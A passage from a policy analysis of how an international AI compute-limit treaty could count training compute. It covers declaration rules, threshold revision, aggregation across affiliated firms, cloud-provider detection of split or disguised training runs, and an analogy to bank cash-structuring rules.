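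These figures are a poor basis for a treaty's counting window because they assume that chips and algorithms keep improving. Epoch AI's update assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. Without the algorithmic progress, the formula gives a maximum run length of 3.3 years, and without either kind of progress, there is no maximum. A treaty that restricted AI research and chip sales would therefore make long runs more attractive. For example, a developer with 16 permitted chips and no lawful way to get more would have little reason to delay starting a run.

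The maximum also applies only to a single run. A commenter on *The longest training run* pointed out that developers can resume from a checkpoint even after improving the training method, so a lineage can continue much longer than any one run.

### When the duty to declare begins

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold or the provider learns that it will. The duty can therefore arise before training starts. Developers of large models can predict the total because they allocate their computing resources in advance, according to the guidelines quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

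A two-week notification period is tolerable for a duty to assess risks, but not for a ban. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its rated speed reaches 10^24 FLOP in three days. If its owner then had two weeks to notify, the cluster could perform almost 5 × 10^24 more FLOP before the deadline.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues requires developers to submit a report before a training run, with the training code, the data and an estimate of total FLOP. The treaty's technical body can approve a set of small changes to the training procedure in advance, and the developer reports each change when making it. But the article on training has no specific rule for a run that exceeds its FLOP estimate.

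The declared total should act as a ceiling. Suppose a developer declares a new model at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, finds that it is still improving and wants to add 3 × 10^23. The revised total is legal, but the developer should have to file it and wait for approval before passing the original figure. The agency could examine a checkpoint during the wait. The developer would lose some time but no work, because training can resume where it stopped.

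Some developers would declare 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP every time to avoid filing revisions. The agency can discourage this by asking for the planned number of parameters and training tokens, which must be consistent with the declared total.

A run planned below the reporting threshold needs no declaration, but if it reaches 10^22 FLOP, its developer should have to stop and file one before continuing. Developers should also report declared runs that ended early or never started. Otherwise, the agency can't distinguish a cancelled run from one that moved elsewhere.

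### Models from before the treaty

The draft's 10^23 FLOP limit on further training of older models is a compromise between counting their past training in full and not counting it at all. If past training didn't count, a developer could start from DeepSeek-V3 and add almost 10^24 FLOP.

The 10^23 limit is too strict for small models. A developer could train a new model from scratch with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, but could add only 10^23 to an old one that had used 2 × 10^23. The same problem affects a run that is half finished when the treaty takes effect. Developers should be able to have an older model counted as new, as long as all its past training is included and the total stays below 10^24.

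A cut-off date also encourages developers to train as much as possible before it. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect in one to two years. In one year, 100,000 H100s at 40 percent of rated speed could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the ban threshold. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that governments might stockpile chips ahead of a ban. Developers would have a similar reason to stockpile models. Negotiators could reduce this incentive by setting the cut-off at the date of signature and banning further training of models that passed the limit after that date.

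A model's weights don't show when someone trained them, so a developer could pass off a new model as an old one. To prevent this, owners could register each older model's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The draft gives states 120 days to register their clusters, and the same deadline could apply to fingerprints. Any model without a registered fingerprint would count as new.

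The lineage window also covers models that someone trains further long after their release. Suppose a company publishes a model in 2028 after training it with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and another company trains it with 2 × 10^23 more FLOP in 2035. The total is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so the second company breaks the limit.

The treaty does not need to discount older compute, though the second company might object that training from 2028 is worth much less by 2035. If algorithms had improved threefold a year, the company could match the old model from scratch with about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, so it would lose almost nothing by starting over. If the treaty had stopped algorithmic progress, the old training would be worth as much as new training and should count in full.

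### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Estimates of how quickly better algorithms and data weaken a fixed compute limit vary widely. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* used 231 models to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. This estimate, which covers only pretraining, is the source of the threefold figure that MIRI cites.

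Most later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central figure of about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes post-training and gets 16-fold or 60-fold for 2023 to 2025, depending on how it averages the data. Its forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an interval from 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold.

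The most recent estimate is lower, at about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four sources to get this figure, but gives half the weight to a measure of the compute needed to run models, so it isn't quite the rate that matters for a limit on training.

The table shows how far a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall in two years to keep covering the same capabilities.

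| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Equivalent limit after two years (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI, pretraining only | 2.8-fold | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 10^22 |
| MIRI, expected rate | 20-fold | 2.5 × 10^21 |

The estimates differ so much partly because developers rarely publish their training compute, which leaves researchers with few models to compare. The estimates also reflect progress under current conditions, which a treaty would change.

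*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency may come from a few innovations that help more at larger scale. In its experiments, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, a cap on training compute would itself slow algorithmic progress. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates from there to 10^23, so a drafter shouldn't rely on this slowdown.

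Distillation could keep progress fast. An early example, DistilBERT, retained 97 percent of its teacher model's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. If a treaty left older models in use, developers would still have strong teachers, so it may be safer to use the higher estimates of progress, which include gains from distillation.

Lowering the limit on total compute also weakens the limit on cluster size. At the tenfold rate, the ban threshold would have to fall to 10^22 FLOP after two years, which 16 H100-equivalents can reach in a week. For a cluster at the size limit to still need two years to reach the threshold, that limit would have to fall to 0.16 of one H100. Even at Tadepalli's rate, it would fall to about 2.5 H100s, and Scher and colleagues expect that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult.

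Revising the thresholds can therefore keep a treaty effective for only a few years unless algorithmic progress slows, so the draft also restricts research and limits monitored runs to a list of approved techniques. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

### Revising the threshold

The Commission must adjust the EU threshold when technology changes, but it could well raise it. The threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, whose training compute has grown about fivefold a year. A ban aimed at a fixed level of danger needs a threshold that moves down, and the treaty should specify this.

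One option is to cut the limit automatically on a schedule. If it fell threefold every year, it would go from 10^24 FLOP to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP in three years. Developers could plan for the cuts, and no one would have to vote on each one.

But the schedule might not match the real rate of progress. If progress were tenfold a year, the limit would be 37 times too high after three years. If progress were only 1.5-fold a year, the limit would be eight times too low by then, and the treaty would ban a lot of harmless training.

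A technical body can respond to evidence instead. Under the draft, it would use evaluations of models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to learn how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. Its weakness is that either the United States or China can veto a change to the limit, as either can with changes in cluster size. If one objects, an emergency cut lapses after 30 days and the old limit returns.

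The two options work better together. The scheduled cuts would take effect by default, the technical body could make faster ones, and slowing the schedule would need the Council's agreement. If there were a deadlock, the limit would then keep falling instead of staying fixed.

A capability test can supplement the count. The European Commission can use one to designate models below 10^25 FLOP, or to exempt a model above it if the provider shows that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. A ban should use the test only to add models, because evaluations can miss dangerous abilities. The test also has to take place during training because, as Barnett points out, once a dangerous model exists, nobody can verify that its owner has deleted every copy. The agency could test a checkpoint each time a run's compute doubles, using the power to pause training that the draft already gives it.

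Every cut to the limit also leaves some lawfully trained models above it. A model trained with 8 × 10^23 FLOP in the first year would exceed a second-year limit of 3.3 × 10^23. The treaty could handle it like a model from before the agreement, which people may use but train only a little further. Approvals for new runs should expire after a year or so. Otherwise, developers could collect approvals under the old limit and use them long after it had fallen.

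## Adding up compute across affiliated firms and partners

A developer can also divide a training effort among companies that each report only their own share. Other areas of law have the same problem, and they use four main tests for treating several companies as one:

- majority ownership: one company owns at least half of another;
- actual control: one company can decide what another does, whatever share it owns;
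- common control: the same parent controls both;
- acting in concert: independent companies have agreed to pursue a goal together.

These tests identify which companies to group together, but not which computation to add up. Two subsidiaries of a conglomerate may be training unrelated models, and the compute for each model should be counted separately.

### Majority ownership

The US government keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American technology. Until September 2025, a listing didn't extend to companies the organisation owned, as the law firm Fenwick explains. A listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary, and if the government listed that subsidiary too, the company could set up another.

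BIS, which also runs American export controls, closed this loophole with its "50% rule" of 29 September 2025. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the rule covered non-US companies in which listed parties owned 50 percent or more, "directly or indirectly, individually or in aggregate". If two listed companies held 30 and 25 percent of a third, the rule covered the third, although neither owned half of it. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year*, the rule brought export controls into line with the US Treasury's 50 percent rule for sanctions.

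A fixed percentage leaves little room for argument, but owners can arrange to stay just below it. A listed company with 51 percent of a subsidiary could sell 2 percent to a friendly investor and keep running the subsidiary. According to Fenwick, the rule was also hard to follow for businesses without good data on who owned their customers.

The affiliates rule applied for only six weeks. The United States suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) later extended this to 10 January 2027, so the rule is not in force in December 2026. China also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months,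 according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

Six weeks is too short to show whether the rule worked. Thomson Reuters reports that BIS estimated the first year of suspension would reduce licence applications by about 245. That is a small number, but it excludes sales that exporters would have abandoned rather than apply for a licence. The episode shows that a government can trade away an ownership rule it controls alone, so a treaty should include such a rule in its own text.

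Ten days after the extension began, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a different ownership test. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computation to certain foreign companies. These are companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, and companies whose "ultimate parent" is headquartered in one of those places. The rule therefore covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, however many holding companies lie between them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s.

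Looking for the ultimate parent works well for subsidiaries but less well for a joint venture with two equal owners, which may have no ultimate parent. BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control.

### Control and linked deals

California's SB 53 defines affiliates by control rather than ownership percentage. An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries, which includes parents, subsidiaries and sister companies.

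SB 53 uses this definition to add up revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law places extra duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Affiliates' revenue counts toward that figure, so a laboratory with $100 million in revenue and a parent with $450 million exceed it together. Without this clause, a large company could avoid the extra duties by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary that earns almost nothing.

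California's statute doesn't combine affiliates' computation. Suppose two sister companies each put 6 × 10^25 operations into the same model. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 is above the state's threshold of 10^26, but neither company has used that much itself, so it is doubtful that either is a frontier developer. The affiliate clause has probably had little effect so far, since the law took effect only in January 2026 and the largest developers pass $500 million without counting their affiliates' revenue.

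SB 53 doesn't define "control", but the EU Merger Regulation of 2004 defines it as rights, contracts or other means that give "the possibility of exercising decisive influence" over a company. Under this definition, an investor with 30 percent of the shares can have control if the other shares are spread among many owners, or if it can veto the budget. The definition covers the 49 percent stake that a majority-ownership test misses, but someone has to read the contracts to apply it.

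The Merger Regulation also has a rule against splitting one deal into several. Under the usual test, the European Commission reviews a deal only if, among other conditions, at least two of the companies involved each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. When a buyer acquires part of a company, only that part's turnover counts for the seller. Without this rule, a buyer could avoid a review by acquiring a division with €400 million of turnover in two halves, each with €200 million.

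Article 5(2) prevents companies from splitting a purchase to avoid review by treating deals between the same parties within two years as a single deal on the date of the last one. The Commission can then review both halves together without having to prove why the parties split the purchase. It is hard to measure how many splits the rule has deterred, because a company that drops the idea leaves no record. The text doesn't cover deals more than two years apart or a second half that goes to an unrelated buyer.

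A compute treaty should count companies as affiliates if they had the same owner at any time in the past two years. Otherwise, a group could sell a subsidiary the day before the subsidiary bought its own chips or claimed its own exemption, and the two would count as unaffiliated. Training runs don't need a similar two-year rule because a model's lineage already connects runs that are years apart.

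### Acting in concert

Section 13(d) of the US Securities Exchange Act requires anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a public company's shares to disclose it, so that nobody can build up a controlling stake in secret. If several investors act as a group to buy, hold or sell the shares, the law treats them as one person, even if none of them owns any of the others. Three funds with 2 percent each must disclose their combined 6 percent if they have agreed to act together, but not if each is acting alone.

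The usual difficulty is proving that the parties agreed to act together. Hedge funds that buy the same shares in the same month may have had the same idea independently, or one may have hinted at its plans to the others.

Joint training is easier to prove than joint share buying. Two companies can't train one model by coincidence, because one has to receive weights, gradients or generated answers from the other. Unless those are public, the exchange is good evidence of an agreement, even if no one can find a contract.

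### How the tests apply to AI companies

The table shows which arrangements each test would treat as one developer. The test in the last column ties the compute count to the model weights, so a developer that continues training from another developer's checkpoint must include the compute already used to train it.

| Arrangement | Majority ownership | Actual or common control | Acting in concert | Following the weights |
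| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two subsidiaries train one model in turn | joined | joined | joined | joined |
| A 50-50 joint venture continues from one parent's checkpoint | joined if exactly half is enough | joined if that parent has decisive influence | joined | joined |
| A cloud company with a minority stake in a laboratory trains the laboratory's model further | separate | depends on the contracts | joined | joined |
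| State-owned companies train unrelated models | joined | depends on who makes the decisions | separate | separate |
| A contractor trains one stage | separate | usually separate | joined | joined |
| Five universities with no common owner train one model | separate | separate | joined | joined |
| A stranger continues an openly released model | separate | separate | separate | joined |

Each parent of a joint venture should count all the computation that went into the weights it uses, rather than a share based on its ownership. Suppose companies A and B own a venture equally, the venture trains a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and A trains its copy with another 4 × 10^23. If A had to count only half of the venture's training, its total would be 8 × 10^23, which is legal under a limit of 10^24, even though its copy was trained with 1.2 × 10^24.

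A control test is hardest to apply to a laboratory and its cloud investor. Microsoft had supplied much of OpenAI's computing capacity and held about 27 percent of the company after its reorganisation in October 2025. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began looking into their relationship in December 2023 and concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but not actual control.

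That took fifteen months, while even the largest training runs often take about three, so a ban can't depend on such a finding. Following the weights gives a quicker answer. If the investor trains its copy of the laboratory's model further, the compute already used to train that model counts toward the investor's total, whatever its shareholding. If the investor only rents out chips, it is a supplier, and owning shares doesn't make it a developer.

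A majority-ownership test would group together every company that a government owns, even a railway and a bank that have never worked together. The EU Merger Regulation avoids this by identifying the group of companies that has independent power to make decisions. A compute treaty could use the same test to add up chip holdings. If a ministry directs several companies to work on one model, the government should have to declare a single project, whether or not it owns them.

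**Contractors** usually have no ownership link with their client and may know only about their own stage of the training. The client should therefore declare the total compute, as the coordinator should for a run spread across several countries. SB 53 has useful wording for this, since it defines a developer to include anyone who "initiated the training". The contractor should also declare the compute it used and refuse any checkpoint that comes without a training record.

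A consortium may have nobody in charge. If five universities each contribute 3 × 10^23 FLOP to training one model, the total is 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and each could blame the other four. A treaty could make every member responsible for the whole total until they name a coordinator, which would give them a reason to name one before training starts.

### Following the owner or following the weights

For a limit on a model's total training compute, it is better to count all the training that went into the model's weights than to add up compute by corporate ownership. The limit exists because of what the finished model may be able to do, which doesn't depend on who owned the company that trained each stage. A group can create or sell a subsidiary in days, but doing so doesn't change how much training went into the weights. Counting by weights also avoids combining the compute of two unrelated models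 just because they belong to the same conglomerate.

Its main disadvantage is that it depends on training records, which a developer can falsify or lose. Ownership is often easier to establish, and an agency can investigate it before training starts.

Ownership also matters for hardware, because there may not yet be any model weights to trace. Suppose a group has 50 subsidiaries in different cities, each with 16 H100s, for a total of 800. Every site stays within the cluster limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and inspectors could not count the sites as one cluster without evidence that they were working together. One site would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so all 50 could reach it in about 15 days, or somewhat longer because training across distant sites is less efficient. A treaty should therefore require each group to declare its total chip holdings above a set amount, even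 if every site is small.

An affiliate test is also useful for exemptions. Ten subsidiaries of one company shouldn't each get an allowance for small contributions to the same model. The test can also support a presumption about missing records. If two affiliates have trained similar models and one can't document where its weights came from, the agency could assume the weights came from the other affiliate until the company shows otherwise.

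Neither approach works well when an unaffiliated developer continues training an openly released model, as when another company adds 2 × 10^23 FLOP to the published model trained with 9 × 10^23. Under an affiliate test, the two companies are unconnected, so neither is over the limit. Following the weights gives the right total but holds the second company responsible for the whole violation, even though it did less than a fifth of the training and may not know how much came before.

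Some accounting rules, including the EU's one-third rule and the exemption for open resources in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would let an unaffiliated developer who continues training a published model ignore the earlier training. That is reasonable for a reporting duty. Under a ban, though, publishing a model would reset its compute count to zero, and a developer could publish a checkpoint so that a partner could continue from it. Counting the earlier compute when affiliates or partners continue the training would help, but an unaffiliated developer could still produce the banned model.

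The compute already used to train the model should therefore count toward the stranger's total, and the treaty should make that figure easy to find. The agency could publish a register of open models showing how much more training each can receive before it reaches the limit. The model above would have 10^23 FLOP left. A developer who relied in good faith on a wrong entry should have to stop training and give up the model, but shouldn't face a penalty.

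A register doesn't help with strangers who ignore it, and anonymous ones may be impossible to find. Negotiators could reduce the risk by banning the publication of weights trained with more than half the limit. A stranger would then have to add at least as much training as the original developer did to exceed the limit. But open research would lose access to the strongest lawful models.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

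Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. One trigger they discuss is a company's annual spending on AI research and development.

A company-wide trigger would remove much of the counting problem. A developer that divides one training run into ten spends about as much as before, so the rule would still cover it. It also wouldn't matter whether the money went to pretraining, reinforcement learning or failed experiments. Caputo (2025) gives a related reason for doubting rules based on models. Regulators could focus on a few large companies by tracking the resources used for pretraining, but there is growing evidence that progress no longer depends mainly on pretraining.

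Views differ on where to draw the line. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* observes that most people in industry and government agree on the need for a legal category for the most advanced AI systems, which suggests that a definition based on models would be easier to pass. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, wants Congress to commission a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which officials would keep up to date. Under that approach, a company would be covered only if its models were dangerous, whatever its size.

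Small companies are the main reason a spending trigger can't replace a limit on training in a treaty. At 40 percent of rated speed, 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100 hours, which costs $1.4 million at $2 an hour. A company could pay for about 700 such runs before it spent $1 billion. This matters less to Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are writing about national rules for the leading developers, than to anyone drafting a ban that starts at 10^24 FLOP.

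A spending trigger also needs an aggregation rule of its own, because a company can divide its spending among subsidiaries.

### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on frontier AI that were pending in the US Congress in early December 2026.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the approach of Ball and Ramakrishnan. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, but the July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows how such a bill can treat affiliates. It has two upper tiers, and a developer's revenue and AI spending count together with those of its affiliates over the previous 36 months:

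| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large frontier developer | more than $50 million | at least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | more than $5 billion | at least $10 billion |

The period moves forward every month, which avoids the calendar-year gap. When the original sponsors introduced the bill, Representative Scott Franklin said that tying coverage to large investments would spare startups, according to Representative Obernolte's office.

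But the company test in the July version applies only to firms that have trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations. A group that spent $20 billion on ten models of 9 × 10^25 operations each would be in neither tier. The bill therefore keeps the weakness of a per-model threshold, which a company-wide trigger could have removed.

The bill does not add up affiliates' computation. If one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a sister company then trains it further with the same amount, the result is a frontier model, because later training counts toward the model's total. It is less clear whether either company is a "frontier developer". The definition requires an entity to have trained such a model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, which could mean the model's total or only the entity's own share. Adding the words "together with its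 affiliates", which the bill already uses for money, would settle the question.

The definition of an affiliate is also flawed, because all three of its branches refer to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it covers a parent that owns its laboratory through a holding company but not one that owns it directly. A court might well reject that reading, but SB 53 avoids the question by covering both direct and indirect control.

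Hashim and colleagues don't discuss affiliates in the other two bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Such a rule depends less on ownership, since the model needs approval whichever subsidiary releases it. The bill still needs a way to decide which models are advanced.

An affiliate clause would matter more in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that its sponsors outlined on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to limit the inputs they use to develop frontier models. If those inputs include compute and the limit applies to each company separately, a corporate group could get a second allowance by opening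 a second lab as a separate company.

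## Adding up compute across cloud customers and providers

An ownership test won't reveal that a developer has split training among cloud accounts or providers if the accounts belong to companies with no visible connection. The providers are the best place to start, because they already measure the compute they rent out.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the main source for this idea, proposes that compute providers help enforce AI rules roughly as banks help enforce rules on money laundering. Providers would keep records, check who their customers are and what they run, and cut off those who break the rules. Researchers have since developed two parts of the proposal further, recognising training from outside measurements and adding up jobs that a customer has split.

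### What a provider can see

The table summarises what Heim and colleagues learned from interviews with six providers and from published privacy policies.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | yes | often |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | yes, for billing | hardly at all |
| Power use, network traffic between machines | yes, for maintenance | only by changing the work, usually at a cost in efficiency |
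| How busy each chip and its memory are | some do | as above |
| Code, training data, model settings | no | not applicable |

The billing records are the most useful because the number of chips and the hours of use set a ceiling on how much the customer can have computed. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can't have performed more than about 2.6 × 10^24 half-precision operations, whatever it ran on them. Counters on the chips can bring the estimate closer to the real figure.

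This ceiling covers all of the customer's work together, so it doesn't show whether the chips trained one large model, trained ten small ones, or answered questions from a chatbot's users. Network records help a little. Providers meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and heavy traffic with machines elsewhere during a training run may mean those machines are taking part.

Providers can't see which model a job trains or which checkpoint it started from, so they can count its operations but can't assign them to a model lineage. Confidential computing might eventually make this possible. It runs a job in a sealed part of the chip, which can certify a fact about the job without revealing the code or data. Heim and colleagues found that nobody had yet fully validated it for this purpose in commercial use.

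### Telling training from other work

In 2022, researchers trained a classifier on records of more than 3,000 jobs and distinguished types of AI work with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues thought that a 5 percent error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. The jobs in the 2022 study were also more uniform than those in a commercial data centre, and nobody had tried to disguise them. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that still no one had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion.

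Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They took nine readings from each chip, a second apart, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia processor. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. Against disguises new to it, it averaged 95.2 percent. When the person disguising the training had studied an earlier version of the classifier, detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent.

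The classifier also labelled 3.06 percent of non-training work as training. If that rate held for whole jobs, a provider with 10,000 such jobs would get about 300 false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a provider can raise the threshold to spare honest customers, but it would then miss more training.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single H200 processor with a probe clamped around its power cables. Five seconds of measurements were enough to distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training, each against a detector trained on the other three but not on that one. The detectors caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth.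 An extra rule raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 percent.

The probe's readings don't pass through software that the chip's operator controls. This matters most when a developer owns its data centre and could forge the software readings. A customer who rents chips has much less control over what the provider measures, so the cheaper software readings may be enough for most cloud customers.

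A narrower check tests whether the power draw matches the work that a customer has declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) includes such a detector, which learns only from recordings of the declared work, without any examples of training. That experiment also used one processor. Rahman and Tajdari tested up to eight and found joint training on several chips easier to recognise, with at least 99.6 percent detection, because the chips have to exchange data. This result is encouraging, but eight chips are far fewer than the thousands in a large cluster.

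### Adding up one customer's jobs

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a method for finding split training runs from such records. They make five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can train the most advanced models.
2. Providers can record the main measurements of each job without violating the customer's privacy.
3. Providers can verify who their customers are.
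4. Providers can report large jobs, and who ran them, to one another or to a central regulator.
5. A developer wants its new model within about 18 months. If detection forces the developer to take three years or more, the method has worked, because by then others will have moved ahead.

The method first sorts jobs with a cruder test than the classifiers above. Any job the customer declares as training counts as training. For other jobs, the provider compares the job's total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines with a threshold for each. A job above all three thresholds is "training", a job above one or two is "potentially training", and a job below all of them is "non-training".

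Seferis and Fist argue that customers can't evade this test by disguising a training job, because they can add fake activity but can't remove the computation that training needs. That seems right for the amount of computation, since the provider knows how many chips it rented out. The test is a much less reliable way to determine what the computation was for. A company that runs a popular chatbot, for example, may exceed all three thresholds without training anything.

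The next step is to add up the jobs that might be training. For every period between the start of a customer's earliest job and the end of its latest, the method calculates:

- the total for jobs that ran one after another;
- the total for jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data;
- the total for both groups together.

If any of these reaches the legal limit, or if the combined rate is high enough, the provider marks the customer for inspection.

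Seferis and Fist use the 10^26 operation limit from Executive Order 14110 as their example, but suggest a threshold of about 10^24 for sorting individual jobs. A provider that ignored every job below 10^26 would discard the parts of a split run before it could add them up. With the lower threshold, a developer would have to split a 10^26 run into more than a hundred parts to keep each one below it.

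Even those parts could come to notice through the rate threshold, which Seferis and Fist set so low that training at that rate would take three to four years. For a 10^26 FLOP model and three years, the threshold is:

10^26 FLOP ÷ 9.5 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s

The rate threshold equals the rated speed of about 1,070 H100s. Suppose a customer runs three jobs in a row on 10,000 H100s, each lasting 47 days. At rated speed, each job uses 4 × 10^25 operations, well under the limit, and the total is 1.2 × 10^26. The first job already runs at about nine times the rate threshold, so the customer is due for inspection from the beginning.

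Whether parallel jobs are counted together depends on the data threshold. Seferis and Fist would set it by multiplying the size of a large model by the number of updates in a training run, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude. For a 200-gigabyte model with 10,000 updates, the product is 2,000 terabytes, and a thousandfold reduction gives a threshold of 2 terabytes. Two clusters that exchanged the full model every 500 updates would send about 4 terabytes each way, only twice the threshold. As training methods come to need less communication, the threshold will have to fall, and more ordinary traffic will exceed it.

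Seferis and Fist argue entirely from assumptions and report no test on real workloads, so nobody knows how many split runs their method would find or how many honest customers it would flag.

The method as written also starts from a single customer identity and a list of that customer's jobs, so if two halves of a run belong to customers with different names, it produces two separate totals. Seferis and Fist intend it to work across accounts and providers, but for this they rely on their third and fourth assumptions, in which they assume that someone else will do the hardest part.

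Seferis and Fist name one failure case, training in which the parts hardly communicate. For example, a developer might train sections of a model almost independently and combine them at the end. Under a rule that follows the weights, all of this work would still count toward the finished model, but a provider would see nothing in the network traffic to connect the jobs. When Seferis and Fist wrote, researchers had tried this only on models far smaller than the most advanced ones.

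The method also works better for a high limit than a low one. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because few companies can afford a 10^26 FLOP run. With a ban at 10^24 FLOP, reducing the other thresholds by the same factor would mean examining any job above 10^22 FLOP. A 10^22 FLOP job costs about $14,000 at $2 per H100-hour. The rate threshold would fall to about 11 H100s. Thousands of ordinary businesses and laboratories could exceed it, and far more than ten providers could supply the chips.

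At such thresholds a provider would need a better classifier, or declarations from customers, to decide which jobs to examine more closely. The provider can still count chips and hours when customers disguise training, so Rahman and Tajdari overstate the problem a little when they say that the defence against split runs collapses if customers can do this. But without a reliable classifier, the provider would have to question nearly every large customer.

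### How banks add up cash

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and people who want to avoid a report can divide their money into smaller sums. US law has separate rules for the bank and the customer.

*Aggregation*, a federal regulation in the eCFR, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it "has knowledge that they are by or on behalf of any person" and either the cash paid in or the cash paid out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. All of the bank's domestic branches count as one bank, and weekend deposits count toward the next business day's total.

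| One person's cash deposits | Does a bank have to add them up? |
| --- | --- |
| $6,000 at each of two branches of one bank on Tuesday | yes, if the bank knows |
| $6,000 on Saturday and $6,000 on Monday at one bank | yes, if the bank knows |
| $6,000 on Tuesday and $6,000 on Wednesday at one bank | no |
| $6,000 at each of two banks on Tuesday | no |

The rule for customers covers the last two cases if the customer meant to avoid a report. The U.S. Code section *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to structure a transaction "with one or more domestic financial institutions" to evade the reporting rules. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The official definition of structuring, quoted by the FFIEC, a council of American bank supervisors, covers transactions of any amount, over any number of days, by people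 acting alone or together.

The rule against structuring covers some deposits that the aggregation rule doesn't. *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring*, from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on several different days. The bank doesn't have to add these deposits up for the cash report, but the customer is still structuring if the purpose was to avoid a report.

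According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, the Supreme Court ruled in *Ratzlaf v. United States* in January 1994 that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Investigators had rarely collected such evidence, so prosecutors had to drop many cases, and people already convicted began to challenge their convictions. Congress removed the requirement that September, and prosecutors now have to prove only that the person acted to evade the report.

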